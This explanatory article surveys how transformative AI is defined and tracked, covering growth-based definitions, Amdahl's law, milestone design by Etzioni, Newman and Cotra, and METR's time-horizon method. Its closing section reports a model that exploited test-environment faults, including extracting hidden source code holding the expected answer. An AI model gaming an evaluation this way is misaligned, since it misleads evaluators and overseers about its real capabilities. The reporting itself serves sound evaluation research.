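# Indicators of transformative AI: how they are defined, measured and tracked

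## What transformative AI is and what an indicator has to show

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An indicator is something observable whose value should affect one's estimate of how near such a change is, or of whether it has already begun. Possible indicators include scores on programming tests, the share of an AI company's research done by AI systems, the range of decisions that firms leave to software, and the growth rate of the world economy. They differ a good deal in how early they change and in how much evidence a change provides.

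### A definition by effect

Holden Karnofsky gave the term its usual meaning at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to any future AI that sets off a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because this leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

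- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets most of the credit for such a transition.
- They could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

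Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. The second is hard to apply as events unfold, because historians may need decades to agree on which technology caused a transition.

The size of the change is easy to underestimate. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who met the definition misread it, partly because consultants and journalists talk so loosely of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the charts, including those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

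Others use "transformative" for smaller changes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) suggested that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even if it had the will, knowledge and resources to try. They sorted such change into three levels by breadth and extremity. "Narrowly transformative" AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most of the important parts of life, as electricity did, and a key sign of it would be a pervasive rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI would change the long-run trends in measures of human progress. Only this top level matches Karnofsky's definition, so evidence that AI has become as important as electricity would not show that it is transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

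Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are cautious about treating the levels as a sequence in which a narrow transformation warns of a radical one, since nuclear weapons did not lead, at least directly, to anything broader. They also leave open the possibility that radical change could arrive with no lesser change before it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is defined by what a system can do, regardless of what happens afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, applies the term mainly to systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. If a company had such a system but kept it in-house for legal or strategic reasons, AGI would exist and society would look much as before. AI could also be transformative without being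 general. Karnofsky imagined systems that lack many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up science enormously.

### The definition by growth rate

Some researchers define transformative AI by a rate of economic growth instead of a historical comparison. Ajeya Cotra took it to mean AI that makes gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grow by about 20 to 30% a year. That is roughly ten times the current rate (Davidson, 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*).

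If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. That is about 23 years at 3% growth, 3.8 years at 20% and 2.6 years at 30%. Over ten years, 3% growth would raise world output by about a third, while 30% growth would multiply it by almost 14.

Davidson points out that growth has accelerated tenfold before, which bears on whether such an acceleration is a reasonable way to define transformative AI. In one long-run data series, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But income per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for about 150 years. Davidson gives some weight to both patterns, but more to the steady one for the near future because its data are more recent and better. The earlier rises show only that growth rates can change a great deal.

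The threshold should also exclude growth that only recovers lost output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) therefore counts growth as explosive only if world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it recovered to 95 the next year, that 36% growth would not count, because the world would still be poorer than before the disaster.

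AI could have very large economic effects and still not meet some definitions of transformative AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a model of AI's economic effects with three scenarios. In the "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and output grows by 15% a year. Anthropic calls these effects transformative, and few people would object to that in ordinary speech, but they don't meet Cotra's growth-based definition. That definition could also exclude AI-driven surveillance or weaponry that permanently reorders political power without raising output much. Karnofsky's third route is meant to cover such cases.

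### Three stages, and early and late signs

It takes a good deal of time and work to get from the first AI system with some ability to a changed society. Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages. In the first, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, deployment, firms and individuals build the capability into widely used products and routines. In the third, AI begins to have measurable effects, at significant scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right.

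The length of the gaps is disputed. Productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, and warn against assuming the old delays will hold. The ChatGPT figure shows how quickly people can get access to a system, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly a hospital or ministry can reorganise its work around one.

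Leading indicators appear before the change they point to, and most belong to the first stage. Examples include results on capability tests and the length of task that a system can finish alone. Sarma and colleagues identify how much AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. Lagging indicators, such as productivity statistics, wages and the growth rate itself, appear only after the change. Signs of deployment, such as the decisions that firms hand over to AI, fall in between. RAND's table of indicators covers both early and late signs.

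An early sign leaves time to act, but there is also a greater chance that the expected change never follows. How much a sign should change an estimate depends on how much more likely the sign is if transformative AI is near than if it is far off. Suppose someone puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 20%, then sees a sign that had a 90% chance of appearing if transformative AI is that close and a 60% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should rise only to about 27%. If the sign had only a 10% chance of appearing when transformative AI is not that close, the estimate should rise to about 69%. A striking event can therefore be a poor indicator if it was likely to happen either way. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to last for years, and Sarma and colleagues observe that none of these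 milestones alone changed policy dramatically.

### Amdahl's law

A spectacular ability can appear long before any large effect, partly because of arithmetic that the computer scientist Gene Amdahl published in 1967 about running one program on many processors. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI can do nine hours of the work but only a person can do the last hour. If AI makes the nine hours instantaneous, the job still takes one hour. It is then ten times faster, and further improvement in AI's part of the work can't make it any faster.

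In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the original working time by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

and however large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − p). With smaller shares the ceiling is very low. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an illustration from chip design in which generating a candidate design takes 20% of the time. An AI that does this part twenty times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast one would manage only 1.25.

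The ceiling also rises unevenly. It is 2 when AI handles half of the job, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so most of the possible gain lies in the last few per cent. Economists find a similar pattern in whole economies, where slow tasks, or "weak links", hold back everything else. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide what to compute. Jones and Tonetti (2026) include weak links in a growth model fitted to American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once AI has automated the last weak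 links. Growth figures could therefore stay steady for a long time in either scenario.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job with fixed proportions, but people usually change a job once part of it becomes faster. They may do more of the faster work, a point that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) credits to John Gustafson, who raised it in 1988 as a counterpoint to Amdahl. They may also replace some of the slower work with faster work, for instance by running a thousand simulations to avoid one slow experiment.

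How much this matters depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling for research of L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where L is the supply of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, no task can make up for another, and at α = 90% the ceiling is ten times the human-only level, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is a hundred times that level. Much of the disagreement about how far AI can accelerate research is about σ, which capability tests don't measure.

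Test scores are also weak evidence about p. To grade a system quickly and fairly, test designers pick tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer, and these tend to be the parts of a job that AI can take over first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises this problem with tests of AI research skill, which leave out the ambiguous goals that real researchers have to manage and the often long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved anything. A system could double its score without shrinking the slow remainder of the job. That remainder may not be human work. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that computing power for experiments would probably limit progress even if AI researchers were abundant, though Forethought still concluded that progress might go 2 to 20 times faster.

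### Executive authority and research output

Two proposed signs seem to get round this difficulty, since both concern what AI does outside a test, and both repay a close look.

Executive authority means that an AI system runs an organisation or a large part of one with wide decision authority, meaning that it may make and carry out many decisions without a human's approval. According to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon anticipated in 1965 machines that could substitute for any human function in organisations. An owner who lets a system hire, spend and set strategy is risking money on its judgement, whereas nobody loses money if a test score misleads. Executive work also involves vague goals and slow feedback, which tests leave out. If human approval takes up a tenth of the time a job needs, speeding up the rest can make the whole job at most ten times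 faster, and letting the system make those decisions itself removes that limit.

A sharp rise in research output seems telling for a different reason. Research may be what brings the transition about. Karnofsky believed that new technologies and ideas had largely driven both the agricultural and the industrial revolution, and put AI that can do all the work of scientists first in the detailed definition. A later essay on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, *Forecasting transformative AI: the biological anchors method in a nutshell*, calls such AI PASTA, meaning systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advance. Davidson describes a loop that might follow: more ideas raise economic output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. If this loop starts, a surge of new results should be visible well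 before the growth statistics move.

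## How milestones are chosen and given exact definitions

A milestone is an indicator defined as an event that either has or has not happened. "AI takes over executive work" and "research output rises sharply" are not yet milestones, because two people could look at the same firm or the same journals and disagree about whether it had happened. Turning such an idea into a milestone requires a reason for choosing that event over others and wording exact enough that different observers would agree.

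### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* called "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". Etzioni doubted that superintelligence was near, and wanted to name signs that would prove the doubt wrong. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, and offered four:

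- AI formulates its own learning problems. A learner driver decides to learn, picks a target such as parallel parking, notices what went wrong and uses the instructor's advice. In 2020 people did all of this on a machine's behalf.
- Self-driving cars drive as well as people do.
- An AI doctor interviews patients, considers complications and consults colleagues, across a wide range of tasks and unexpected circumstances.
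- AI passes limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Etzioni's bar was a substantive dialogue with Amazon's Alexa on a rich topic.

Etzioni left out victories at games such as Go, which he credited to the engineers who framed the problem. He also left out the full Turing test because he thought a machine that passed it would already be at human level.

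Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which satisfies the dialogue canary. The self-driving canary is mostly satisfied too. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published debate with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee judges that the taxi company Waymo basically has working self-driving technology, though it will need years to replace most taxis. No system does the whole range of a doctor's work, so AI doctors in Etzioni's sense do not yet exist. The learning canary is the hardest to judge. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter Cotra edits, AI agents in 2026 can run for a long time, start other agents and instruct them, but AI research would probably stall within weeks if it depended on them alone. Etzioni set no threshold for deciding whether this counts.

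The signs also came in a different order than Etzioni expected. He had expected the Turing test to be passed last, but in 2023 the software engineer Steve Newman wrote in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* that language models had started to pass it. The success of self-driving cars is weak evidence about general ability because the cars are fairly specialised. As Cotra points out in the debate with Lee, they can only drive, and many have purpose-built parts for jobs such as route planning.

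A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know…"* (2020), accepted most of the canaries as strong signs but disputed Etzioni's claim that there would be ample time to design off-switches after a canary fell. It argued that if canaries fall only when human-level AI is close, there may be little time left, and preparation could take many years. Aryeh Englander was less worried about this, and suggested in *New article from Oren Etzioni* (2020) that nobody could deploy self-driving cars and AI doctors without first solving limited versions of the safety problem. Englander left open whether those solutions would also work for more general AI.

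### Mapping which advances depend on others

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a procedure for choosing canaries. They were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts when some kind of AI will arrive, because the answers show that experts disagree but not why, or what would change their minds.

The procedure starts with interviews in which experts describe the obstacles to human-level AI. Machine-learning researchers know where today's methods fail, though they have no special knowledge of when human-level AI will arrive, and psychologists know which human abilities machines lack. Overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, which allow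 progress on many others, and the bottlenecks, which must be reached before some important later advance is possible.

For a trial run, *Artificial Canaries* drew on interviews with 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields about what kept current methods from matching an average adult at economically relevant tasks. Three candidates came out of it:

- Representations that split an input into separate parts and let the system recombine them, which might support grammar, mathematical reasoning and the forming of concepts.
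- Flexible memory, meaning the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge, which might allow a system to keep learning as new information comes in.
- The ability to use concepts that do not appear in the visual features of a scene, such as number or intention.

The experts supplied the limitations, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map's arrows themselves. The dependencies it shows are therefore two people's view, and they describe the map as far from definitive. Flexible memory has remained a good choice. Five years later, Planned Obsolescence still listed flexible long-term memory and learning on the job among the abilities in which AI agents lag behind people.

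Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low bar for calling something a canary, because watching a false one wastes some effort, while missing a real one could be much worse. They also acknowledge that an advance might unlock the next ones so fast that the warning leaves no time to act, and that a good map might speed up the advances it warns of by showing researchers where to work.

### Comparing a fast and a slow scenario

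In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman (2025) wrote out the slowest and the fastest future he could defend, then looked for differences between them. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet.

| | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Gains stay within self-contained tasks that have clear right answers | Gains spread to messy tasks without clear answers |
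| Agents | Mostly poor results, with pundits still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030 | Useful across many workplaces from 2026 |
| AI research | AI doubles the pace of the human researchers | AI does most of the innovating, and gains compound |
| Major breakthroughs | One every few years | At least one a year |
| Spending | Perhaps a temporary pullback | Data-centre spending keeps growing geometrically |
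| Outcome | By 2035 AI is at least as embedded in daily life as the smartphone, without drastic change | AGI is hard to imagine before the end of 2028, but possible soon after |

A sign is of little use if it is expected in both the fast and slow scenarios. AI models keep producing increasingly impressive results on hard benchmarks in both, so a record score in mathematics can't by itself show which scenario is happening. Newman thought the most important difference was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see it. His public list therefore includes agents that keep to a plan for several hours on the open internet, systems that resist attempts to trick them, and users who find long tasks worth the wait and the cost. In the fast scenario, he expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

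An illustrative calculation shows how such a sign should change a belief. Suppose someone gives the fast scenario a 30% chance and the slow one 70%, and thinks that agents will be in wide use by a certain date with probability 0.6 in the fast scenario and 0.2 in the slow one. If the sign appears, Bayes' rule gives the fast scenario a probability of

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 56%

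If the date passes without the sign, the probability drops to 0.12 ÷ 0.68, or about 18%. A second sign with the same probabilities would raise 56% to 79%, but only if the two signs were independent within each scenario. Newman's signs aren't independent, because firms won't rely on agents that fall for scams. Resistance to trickery is therefore partly a condition for the adoption of agents, and seeing both raises the probability by less than the formula gives.

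The calculation also assumes that one of the two scenarios is true, but Newman meant them as outer limits. If the truth lies between them, the indicators should give mixed readings. Slow adoption is ambiguous in any case. Regulation and entrenched interests could delay AI's spread through the wider economy without slowing its development, so Newman would not count such delays against the fast scenario. But if adoption is slow because of plain inertia, AI may still be too inflexible to fit into a workplace as a new employee would.

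### Cotra's milestones

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) worked back from the most extreme outcome to propose a replacement for "AGI", a term she thought had become too easy to water down. One commentator had just claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, though it could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. Her alternative is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died.

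To meet this condition, the systems would have to repair the power supply, mine quartz, etch chips and construct buildings, and eventually find new materials and sources of energy. If people still did the construction work at power stations, even very capable AI might not meet it for lack of robots. Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI and chip companies to automate their own production as soon as they can, and thinks that anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about the future rather than about the meaning of words.

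Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. He also doubts that robots will soon match the human hand or run for years without costly repairs. Chip factories also depend on knowledge that isn't in any textbook, such as which settings a particular machine needs.

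Lee and Cotra both said that the number and quality of humanoid robots could change their minds within two or three years. Lee cares about humanoid robots because specialised machines could spread very widely while still needing a person to do the last 1% of the job. Cotra would also like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people it needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. This count would be a better indicator than the milestone itself, because it can fall year by year and nobody will ever test the milestone by removing everyone from the chain. Cotra expects a period when a few people still work in parts of the chain and no one knows whether AI could replace them.

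Later in 2026, Planned Obsolescence added three milestones that apply to any sector of the economy. Cotra applies each to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants.

| Milestone | Condition | Cotra's expectation for AI research | Cotra's expectation for AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | With no people, output falls by less than 100% | Very close, and conceivably already here | After AI research supremacy |
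| Parity | Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people | A couple of years after adequacy | As AI and robots spread through the chain |
| Supremacy | With no people, output rises | Within a year of parity | Last of the six |

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Output would fall by 100% without people, because no tractor would run, and yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines. These losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other, so dividing a sector's output between them can't show how automated it is. At parity, people would probably still be better at many important subtasks. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

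Small changes in such definitions matter a lot when the expected date is close. Cotra reckons that when powerful AI is forecast to be only a few years away, a different definition can double or triple that time. Her own milestone for the full automation of AI research is somewhat beyond parity: the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave this a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gave full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 a chance of slightly under 30%. The two figures are comparable only if both forecasters use the same cut-off, and Cotra calls her 25% pretty arbitrary.

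No company will fire its researchers to test whether AI has reached these milestones. Adequacy in particular could pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could only just do it.

### Uneven abilities and RAND's five domains

Some AI researchers object that there is no threshold to look for. As Sarma and colleagues explain the objection, AI abilities are uneven, so one system may write code like an expert and fail at elementary physical reasoning, and nobody agrees on how to combine such results into one measure. If abilities stay uneven, the question of when AGI will arrive has no clear answer.

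This objection is a bigger problem for progress reports than for definitions, because a threshold can be clear even if progress towards it is not. If AGI means performing every task at the level of a human expert, a system that falls short on some tasks has not reached it. But a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very near the threshold or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Cotra's milestones avoid part of this difficulty because they depend on the output of a whole sector rather than an average of abilities, but they also leave open how hard the remaining tasks will be.

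Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several kinds of evidence, and they link each to a dispute it could help settle. They intend the list for regular assessment, not as automatic triggers.

| Domain | What to monitor | Dispute it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that memorised answers can't solve | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning or have fundamental limits |
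| Automation of AI research | Share of AI research and engineering tasks that AI largely does; AI's part in new research directions | Whether AI could compress future timelines by speeding up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity of workers at different skill levels; adoption beyond pilots; national productivity figures | How long economic change lags behind capability |
| Computing investment | Cost of training runs; whether larger ones still bring better abilities | Whether current methods face diminishing returns at extreme scale |
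| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of skills relevant to national security, such as cyberattacks | Whether AI is moving from theoretical knowledge to practical operations |

The last column is meant to prevent the common mistake of treating any impressive result as evidence on every question. A record score on a reasoning test is evidence about the limits of current methods, but hardly any evidence about how fast hospitals or banks will change. The table contains no thresholds, but elsewhere Sarma and colleagues suggest that assumptions of slow progress would need revision if AI systems could complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI had substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. The second threshold doesn't specify whether the 50% refers to hours, tasks or spending, and an observer would still have to decide what "substantially" means.

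### The parts of an operational definition

An operational definition is an exact rule for deciding whether a milestone has occurred. It needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, a baseline for comparison, a data source, a judge and a date. Cotra's revenue forecast for 2026 comes close to having all of them. The quantity is the combined December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, multiplied by twelve. Her median is $110 billion, against a baseline of $30.5 billion a year earlier, and her forecasts run until 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 31 December. Sage, which ran the forecasting survey and judged the results, supplied the figures for the previous year.

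An inaccurate baseline had distorted the previous year's forecast. Cotra forecast $17 billion for December 2025, and the true figure was $30.5 billion. Sage had given her a baseline of $4.5 billion, but a friend who looked into it put the figure at about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth rate to that higher baseline would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, a much smaller miss. An error in the baseline can therefore make a forecaster look less accurate than she was and make a technology seem to have grown faster than it did.

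Other milestones on Cotra's list are vivid but defined much less exactly. She thought AI would probably be able to organise a birthday party for about twenty children by the end of 2026, but not a typical wedding with 100 guests. Where a direct test is too expensive, she relies on the judgement of friends who understand AI well, though different friends might judge differently. She notes that a precise definition would also have to cap how much the AI may spend on computing.

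Numbers and dates also make it easier to notice an error early. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI abilities, to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system completes at a given success rate, here 50%. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she found her software forecasts much too conservative. She could not have found this error if she had predicted only that AI would "get much better at coding".

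### Flukes, proxies and shifting work

Many milestones take the form "an AI does X for the first time", and these can be met by a fluke. In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories, aphorisms and poetry by a simple program called Racter. The first published book by a computer therefore came decades before language models, and it showed almost nothing about machines' ability to write. As Second Thoughts points out, people were interested in the book only because a computer had written it. Similarly, early programs "passed" the Turing test mainly because the judges were unqualified.

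For scientific discoveries, Newman sets a bar that does not depend on novelty, such as publication in a competitive journal or use in a commercial product. He excludes work that people value only because AI produced it. He also excludes results from narrow systems such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, because they are weak evidence of general ability. Even then, he would wait for several results in different fields, because the first few might be luck.

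A milestone can also measure a convenient proxy for the ability that matters. GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the memory or reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. More realistic tasks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) describes GDPval, a benchmark of real job tasks that OpenAI built with hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted.

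Newman therefore prefers milestones in which somebody has something to lose. One is that businesses let a language model talk to an upset customer and decide on a refund, with no more oversight than a human employee would have. A firm would be unlikely to do this if customers could talk the model into giving undeserved refunds, so its choice is evidence that the model is robust in a way that is hard to test directly. Similar reasoning supports watching executive roles.

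Real work changes as AI improves, however, and this can ruin the measurement. Newman first considered measuring the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI could resolve. But once AI can handle a type of request, people will use it to clear those requests from the list, so the share that AI can resolve will always be close to zero, however good it gets. The programmer David Glazer suggested measuring the share of closed requests that AI had resolved without human help. That share can rise, but it is a noisy, lagging measure of all AI tools together and can't be used to test a new one. The work on freelance marketplaces and in job descriptions also changes as AI improves, so measures based on them have the same weakness.

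Newman thought only two milestones on his list met all his criteria: acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is a questionable choice, since an exam with set problems is the kind of stand-in he warns against.

### Rewriting a vague milestone

Some form of "AI agents are widely adopted" appears on most lists, including Newman's, but almost every word of it is open to dispute. The version below illustrates how one might define it more exactly.

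| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of private-sector employees whose employer, in the past month, used the result of at least one task that an AI agent finished with no human step in between, and that would take a skilled worker four hours or more |
| Threshold | At least 30%, in two consecutive quarters |
| Baseline | The answer to the same question in the survey's first quarter |
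| Source | A quarterly survey of a representative sample of firms by the national statistics office |
| Judge | The statistics office, by its published estimate; if the margin of error includes 30%, the milestone has not occurred |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |

The four-hour minimum and the ban on human steps exclude ordinary chat assistants, which would be common in both Newman's slow and fast scenarios and so could not distinguish between them. Requiring two consecutive quarters guards against a single odd survey. Counting employees instead of firms stops many tiny businesses from deciding the result.

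The survey would count a company of 10,000 people that used an agent once the same as one that used agents all day, so it should also ask how many such tasks agents finish per employee. Managers would have to estimate how long a person would take, and those estimates will get worse once no employee does the task any more. To limit this, the statistics office could time skilled workers on a fixed set of sample tasks at the start and give managers the results for comparison.

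## Tests of what AI systems can do

Most AI tests report the share of questions that a system answers correctly. These scores make it hard to compare systems across years because every test eventually becomes saturated, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. METR addresses this by converting results into the time humans need to do the same tasks. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one capability index.

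### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method that METR used until mid-2026, which has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a result that a program can score.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours.
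3. The AI system tries each task six times, with tools for working on a computer. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

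log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is about 1.39, and the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). If β were 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of only about two. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

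A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would be faster, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of that person's work.

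The human times are a weak point of the method. Nguyen and Fithian report that a typical task had about four human attempts, and for 29% of tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong by the typical difference between two people. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

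### From half a minute to a working week

The earliest figure in this series comes from Wikipedia's article on METR. The latest comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's reporting on METR's November 2026 update.

| System | Date | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | Wikipedia |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
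| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | Planned Obsolescence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Planned Obsolescence |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 (METR update) | About a working week | Faisal |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 4,000-fold, or twelve doublings, in under five years. The doublings have also become faster. METR originally estimated one every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, the rate was about tenfold a year. That post forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, used a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown hadn't come by November, when Faisal gave the doubling time as 3.6 months. At seven months per doubling,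 the horizon would take more than three years to grow from a working week to a working year of about fifty weeks. At 3.6 months, it would take about twenty months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. It changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If every human completion time is too low by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR's most skilled testers tended to get the hardest tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

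A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but a straight line on METR's chart doesn't prove that the underlying ability improved at a constant rate.

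### The top of the range

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set had too few long tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 that January, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The best systems were soon solving many of those long tasks too, which left only a handful to determine the task length at which success rates fell to 50%.

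The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the estimates. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20% but affected older ones less.

Cheating had an even larger effect in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

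- If a run with cheating counts as a failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards those runs, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If a run with cheating counts as a success, the horizon is more than 270 hours.

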